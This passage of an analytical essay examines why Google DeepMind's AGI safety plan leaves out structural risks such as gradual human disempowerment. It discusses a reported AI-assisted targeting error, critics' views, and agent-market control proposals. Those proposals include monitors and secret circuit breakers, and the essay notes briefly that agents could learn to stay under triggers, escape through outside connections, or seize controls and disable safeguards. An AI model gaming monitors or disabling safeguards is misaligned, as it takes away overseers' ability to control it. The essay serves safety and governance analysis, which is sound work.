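If Maven recommended the school because its data were out of date, that would be a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, caused by missing information. It is less clear that the AI's output "directly" caused the deaths, because David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a human made the final decision. But human approval is a weak safeguard if the reviewer has little time or information to check the recommendation. Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Reviewers who saw only the old information would also have had little reason to doubt the target.

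Precautions against this kind of error existed, but the military had weakened or ignored them. Michigan Public reported that Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, and that the defence secretary had cut it back sharply. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says sources told CNN that officers, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If these accounts are right, they fit the exception closely, because Shah and colleagues expect safety engineering to contain mistakes only "as long as we continue to apply" it, and the pressure to act quickly in war gives people a reason to stop applying it. A better system might also have prevented the strike by comparing the old record with public satellite images, which supports their view that more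 capable AI would make fewer mistakes.

The Minab strike probably doesn't count as severe harm in the paper's sense, because it did not harm humanity as a whole. The death toll is well above California's threshold but far below OpenAI's, and Michigan Public described the strike as potentially one of the US military's deadliest incidents involving civilians in decades. The strike therefore doesn't refute the claim that mistakes rarely cause severe harm, but it exposes a gap in the proposal to keep AI out of extreme-stakes settings. A rule about nuclear weapons would not have covered it. Choosing one conventional target may not look like an extreme-stakes decision, but when a system suggests a thousand targets in a day, the same fault in its data can affect many of them.

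## Why structural risks were left out, and the objections

Shah and colleagues left out mistakes because they thought them unlikely to cause severe harm. They call structural risks serious, although they note that some may not count as severe. They argue that a developer's technical plan is the wrong place to solve structural risks.

The paper gives examples of structural risks to individuals, society and global security. For individuals, AI-generated entertainment and artificial companions could distract people from more genuine pursuits and relationships. People may also lose their sense of achievement as AI does more of their work, or no longer know what to trust when most information comes from AI. In society, humanity could gradually lose control as AI takes over political and economic responsibilities. Misinformation and inequality could make democracies harder to run, while AI surveillance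 could help a dictatorship last indefinitely. The paper also lists the possibility that AI systems are conscious, which would raise the question of how people should treat them. Globally, AI could upset the balance between attack and defence by making deniable attacks easier.

Most of the individual harms would probably fall outside the plan anyway because they aren't severe enough. But a permanent dictatorship or a permanent loss of human control would be as bad as almost anything the plan is meant to prevent, so severity can't explain why the plan leaves them out.

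### The reasons

Shah and colleagues group risks by remedy, and structural risks have no remedy in common. For example, better methods of tracing deniable attacks would not help someone who no longer finds their work meaningful. Each risk often needs what they call a "bespoke" approach. By their own criterion, structural risks hardly form a single area. The lack of a common remedy explains why the paper has no general plan for structural risks, but not why it has no plan for any particular one, such as gradual disempowerment.

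A developer also can't apply many of the remedies, which often require new norms or institutions. Google can't write a treaty or decide how a country taxes AI profits. It has more influence over some of the other examples. A company with a popular assistant chooses whether to train it to encourage dependence and whether to have it offer one moral view or several. Competition limits these choices, since users may prefer a rival's more engaging product. But competition also limits safeguards against misuse, and the plan still includes those safeguards.

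What counts as a solution may also be a political question. If AI did most paid work, some voters might be satisfied with a generous income for everyone, while others would want people to keep making the important decisions. A company has no right to settle that for them, but it could stay neutral and measure how much influence people are losing.

Under the paper's fuller definition of structural risk, "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" the cause. If that is true, people can respond once they observe the harm, and there is much less need to plan in advance.

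Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important" than technical work, and expect alignment research to help with it. For example, a legislature might want to stop AI from making users dependent on it, but be unable to define dependence precisely. If developers learn how to train models towards such imprecise targets, regulators can require them to do so once the legislature passes a law.

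### Pressures behind misuse and accidents

Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper, had warned against too narrow a view of AI risk six years earlier, when he directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that dividing risks into misuse and accidents draws attention to the last step before a harm, such as the person who abused the technology or the system that failed.

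Their clearest example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

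AI can also create such pressures. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI let a state's rivals locate its hidden missiles and submarines, its leaders might feel forced to strike first in a crisis, even if their aims were purely defensive. A war could start this way without anyone misusing an AI or any AI malfunctioning.

Shah and colleagues cite this article and treat structural risks as a separate area, so they haven't overlooked the problem. But structural pressures also affect the risks they do plan for. Every safeguard in their plan depends on the developer being willing to pay for it and accept the delay. The kind of pressure that led Uber's engineers to disable a brake could lead an AI company to skip monitoring or release a model too early. Shah and colleagues hope for common standards, but their plan includes nothing that would make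 developers follow them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe partly support the exclusion, because they also think no company or country can deal with many of these risks alone. But they differ from the paper on timing. Countries need a shared definition of the problem, ways to monitor one another and credible punishments for those who break the rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw these difficulties as a reason to start early, while the situation was relatively calm. They recommended bringing in historians and social scientists, who study how wars and other disasters happen without anyone wanting them.

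### Gradual disempowerment and the time to respond

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gives the strongest reason to doubt that slow harms leave plenty of time. The Google DeepMind paper cites it on the gradual loss of human control.

They start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. People bring this about deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need their labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because someone needs their work. A government that depends on taxes from workers also has a reason to give them a say.

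If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose both kinds of influence. A strike has little force when the employer can replace the strikers with AI. A government that taxes AI profits has less need to listen to its citizens. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. Even expecting automation speeds this up, because people stop training for jobs they think AI will take, so employers rely more on AI. Citizens could try to use the state to protect their economic power, but the companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits to influence policy and public opinion.

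This could happen without a hostile AI or a sudden jump in capability. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people might at first stay wealthy through investments or government payments while directing a shrinking share of the economy. Rapid growth could hide the change. In "absolute disempowerment", AI outcompetes people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

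People therefore have less time to stop a harm than the harm takes to unfold. If disempowerment takes thirty years but people lose the power to reverse it after ten, they have only those ten years to act. For much of that time the economy may appear to be thriving.

If AI progress accelerates, as the paper assumes, this period could be even shorter. Shah and colleagues cite a forecast by Tom Davidson, whose median estimate is three years between AI that can automate 20% of human cognitive labour and AI that can automate nearly all of it. A change that fast could begin after one election and finish before the next. They also cite economists who expect much less, such as Daron Acemoglu, who predicted that AI would add at most 0.9% to US GDP over ten years. If Acemoglu is right, there may be plenty of time. But Shah and colleagues build their technical plan around fast progress, so they shouldn't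 count on slow progress when they set structural risks aside.

They could reply that AI would also help institutions move faster, as they expect it to do for safety research. But while AI might draft a good law in minutes, legislators would still have to agree on it, and voters would need time to see its effects. They could also say that a harm too fast to counteract isn't structural by definition. That removes the contradiction, but rapid disempowerment that nobody intended would then belong to none of the four areas.

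The argument of Kulveit and colleagues has its own weaknesses. They describe how disempowerment could happen but don't show that it had begun, and labour's stable share of income suggests that, by this measure, it hadn't. They also assume that AI will compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, which earlier technologies never did. Governments don't always neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway gets a large part of its public revenue from oil and is still a democracy, but this is only mildly reassuring because it was a democracy before it found oil and its economy still needs its people to work.

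### What critics said about the paper

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also think structural harms deserve more attention, but they expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they ranked systemic risks, such as growing inequality and the concentration of power, above catastrophic ones. A slow spread would give people longer to respond, which supports the premise Shah and colleagues rely on. But if their ranking is right, the plan leaves out the more important risks. Like Kulveit and colleagues, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Narayanan and Kapoor were making a general case rather than reviewing Google DeepMind's choice of scope.

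Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, called the paper an "admirable effort" but said that "much more is needed", Nolan (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*. He didn't mention the exclusion of structural risks, although he warned of unprecedented social and political upheaval, which sounds like a structural concern. He also said that companies are much closer to building superhuman AI than to understanding how to control it, which is mainly a worry about misalignment, a risk the plan covers.

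Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, told TechCrunch that a more realistic concern was AI learning from its own inaccurate outputs as these spread across the internet. People who use chatbots to find the truth might then believe convincing falsehoods. Her concern comes closer to a criticism of the paper's scope, because it resembles the paper's own example of people no longer knowing what to trust. But Wachter proposed a different priority and didn't respond to the reasons for leaving structural risks out.

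Wachter had made a fuller case the year before, with Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. Their concern was "careless speech", untruthful AI output that could do society long-term harm. Wachter blamed incentives to limit developers' liability and maximise profit at the expense of truth, according to the University of Oxford (2024). Developers can adopt some of the remedies themselves, such as being open about training data and building fact checking and confidence scores into a model's outputs. If these work, developers can do more about at least this structural risk than Shah and colleagues suggest, although it might take a law to make them pay for the remedies.

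### Who should do the work

Mowshowitz defended the paper's scope. He wrote that Google "doesn't get to Do Governance" and should lay out the whole problem and explain which parts it is working on. He thought it would be fantastic if Google solved misuse and misalignment, though he believed humanity would still be on course to lose.

Another argument for leaving out structural risks is that a company that earns money from AI has a conflict of interest when it designs the institutions that will govern AI, and voters didn't choose it for the job. But it knows a lot about misuse and misalignment, and it controls the models. A technical paper would also probably do a poor job of redesigning the economy.

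But a division of labour works only if someone does the remaining work. Mowshowitz worried that no one might do the long-term safety research, which the paper also gives less attention. He would have liked universities to take it on, but he thought they were too slow and lacked the resources. He also feared that decisions which seem beneficial now could lead people to lose control over society's direction, even before AI takes over. A company can leave lawmaking to governments and still be responsible for such decisions, because it chooses what to build and how quickly to release it.

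A more hopeful reply is that solving misalignment would give people honest advisers. An aligned AI could warn its users that they were giving up too much control, and they could then change course. But many of them couldn't do so alone. A manager may understand that automation is weakening workers' influence and automate anyway because competitors will. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time, since economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another. Warnings would be more useful if they reached millions of voters and officials at once and AI also helped them negotiate an agreement. That would require companies to train their assistants to warn people against relying on the companies' own products.

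### Google DeepMind's later work

Since April 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers have done far more work on risks from many interacting AI agents than on the slow loss of human influence. The research on agents addresses a weakness in the original plan that Mowshowitz pointed out. Shah and colleagues assume that dangerous capabilities will arise in advanced models that developers build centrally, but they acknowledge that the danger could instead come from many easily reproduced components working together. Safeguards on one component would then achieve little, because an attacker could build another version without them.

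In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from this possibility. All five worked at Google DeepMind, and one, Sébastien Krier, had also worked on the April plan. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that can do together what none could do alone. To produce a financial report, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, while a fourth assigns the tasks and combines the results. Businesses have a reason to build such networks because specialised agents are often cheaper than the most advanced model. There might be no clear moment when a network became AGI, so people could fail to notice.

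Tomašev and colleagues propose confining agents to controlled markets with four layers of defence: rules for the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity rose abnormally, which could contain a crash like the one caused by thousands of agents selling at once. The market's operators would keep some triggers secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. Agents would also pay for harm to others, so one that filled a shared database with redundant material would pay a higher fee for making searches slower and less accurate.

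This proposal weakens the claim that each structural risk needs its own remedy, since the same market rules could limit crashes, price-fixing and the hoarding of computing power. It also shows that a developer's researchers can design institutions even if the developer can't impose them.

Tomašev and colleagues leave several problems open and say that many of their measures still need development. Agents are useful because they can affect the outside world, but every connection to it gives a dangerous system a possible way out. Human checkers may be unable to keep up. Working out which agents caused a collective harm is hard, although company law offers a precedent by holding a firm liable as a single entity. Safety checks could make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. Whoever captured the market's central controls, whether powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself,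 could turn off the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

Someone would also have to get the agents into such a market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on which the proposal builds, classifies agent economies by whether people design them or they emerge spontaneously, and by how open they are to the human economy. By default, an agent economy emerges spontaneously and is completely open, so in practice agents take part in the existing economy. Changing this would require the kind of collective decision that the April plan leaves to others.

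A safe market for agents would not necessarily protect human influence either. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a mature agent economy in which people mainly direct the agents and verify their work. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the market could never crash and still leave people with little real control over it.

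In June 2026, Google DeepMind published *Three Layers of Agent Security*, a framework for policymakers. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, summarise its proposals as better security for individual agents, better security for systems of many agents, and more support for cyber defenders and for resilience across the wider ecosystem. Shah and Flynn, who had both worked on the April plan, now describe agent security as a shared task for industry, policymakers and academia, which leaves open who would pay for it and who would enforce it. The framework is about security, so it doesn't cover the gradual transfer of work and political decisions to AI.

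The DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started, comes closer to that subject. It publishes essays about a world with AGI, and its founders call for urgent interdisciplinary work on what AGI will mean for humanity. In *Economic policy for AGI*, Julian Jacobs (one of Tomašev's co-authors) and Alex Imas evaluate eleven policies for managing economic disruption from AI. This is the sort of work the April plan deferred, and it leaves the choice of policy to society, where Shah and colleagues thought it belonged. Policies that replaced lost wages would help with absolute disempowerment, but people could receive a good income and still lose influence. The institute presents its essays as conversation starters, not Google's official view, so they don't commit the company to anything.
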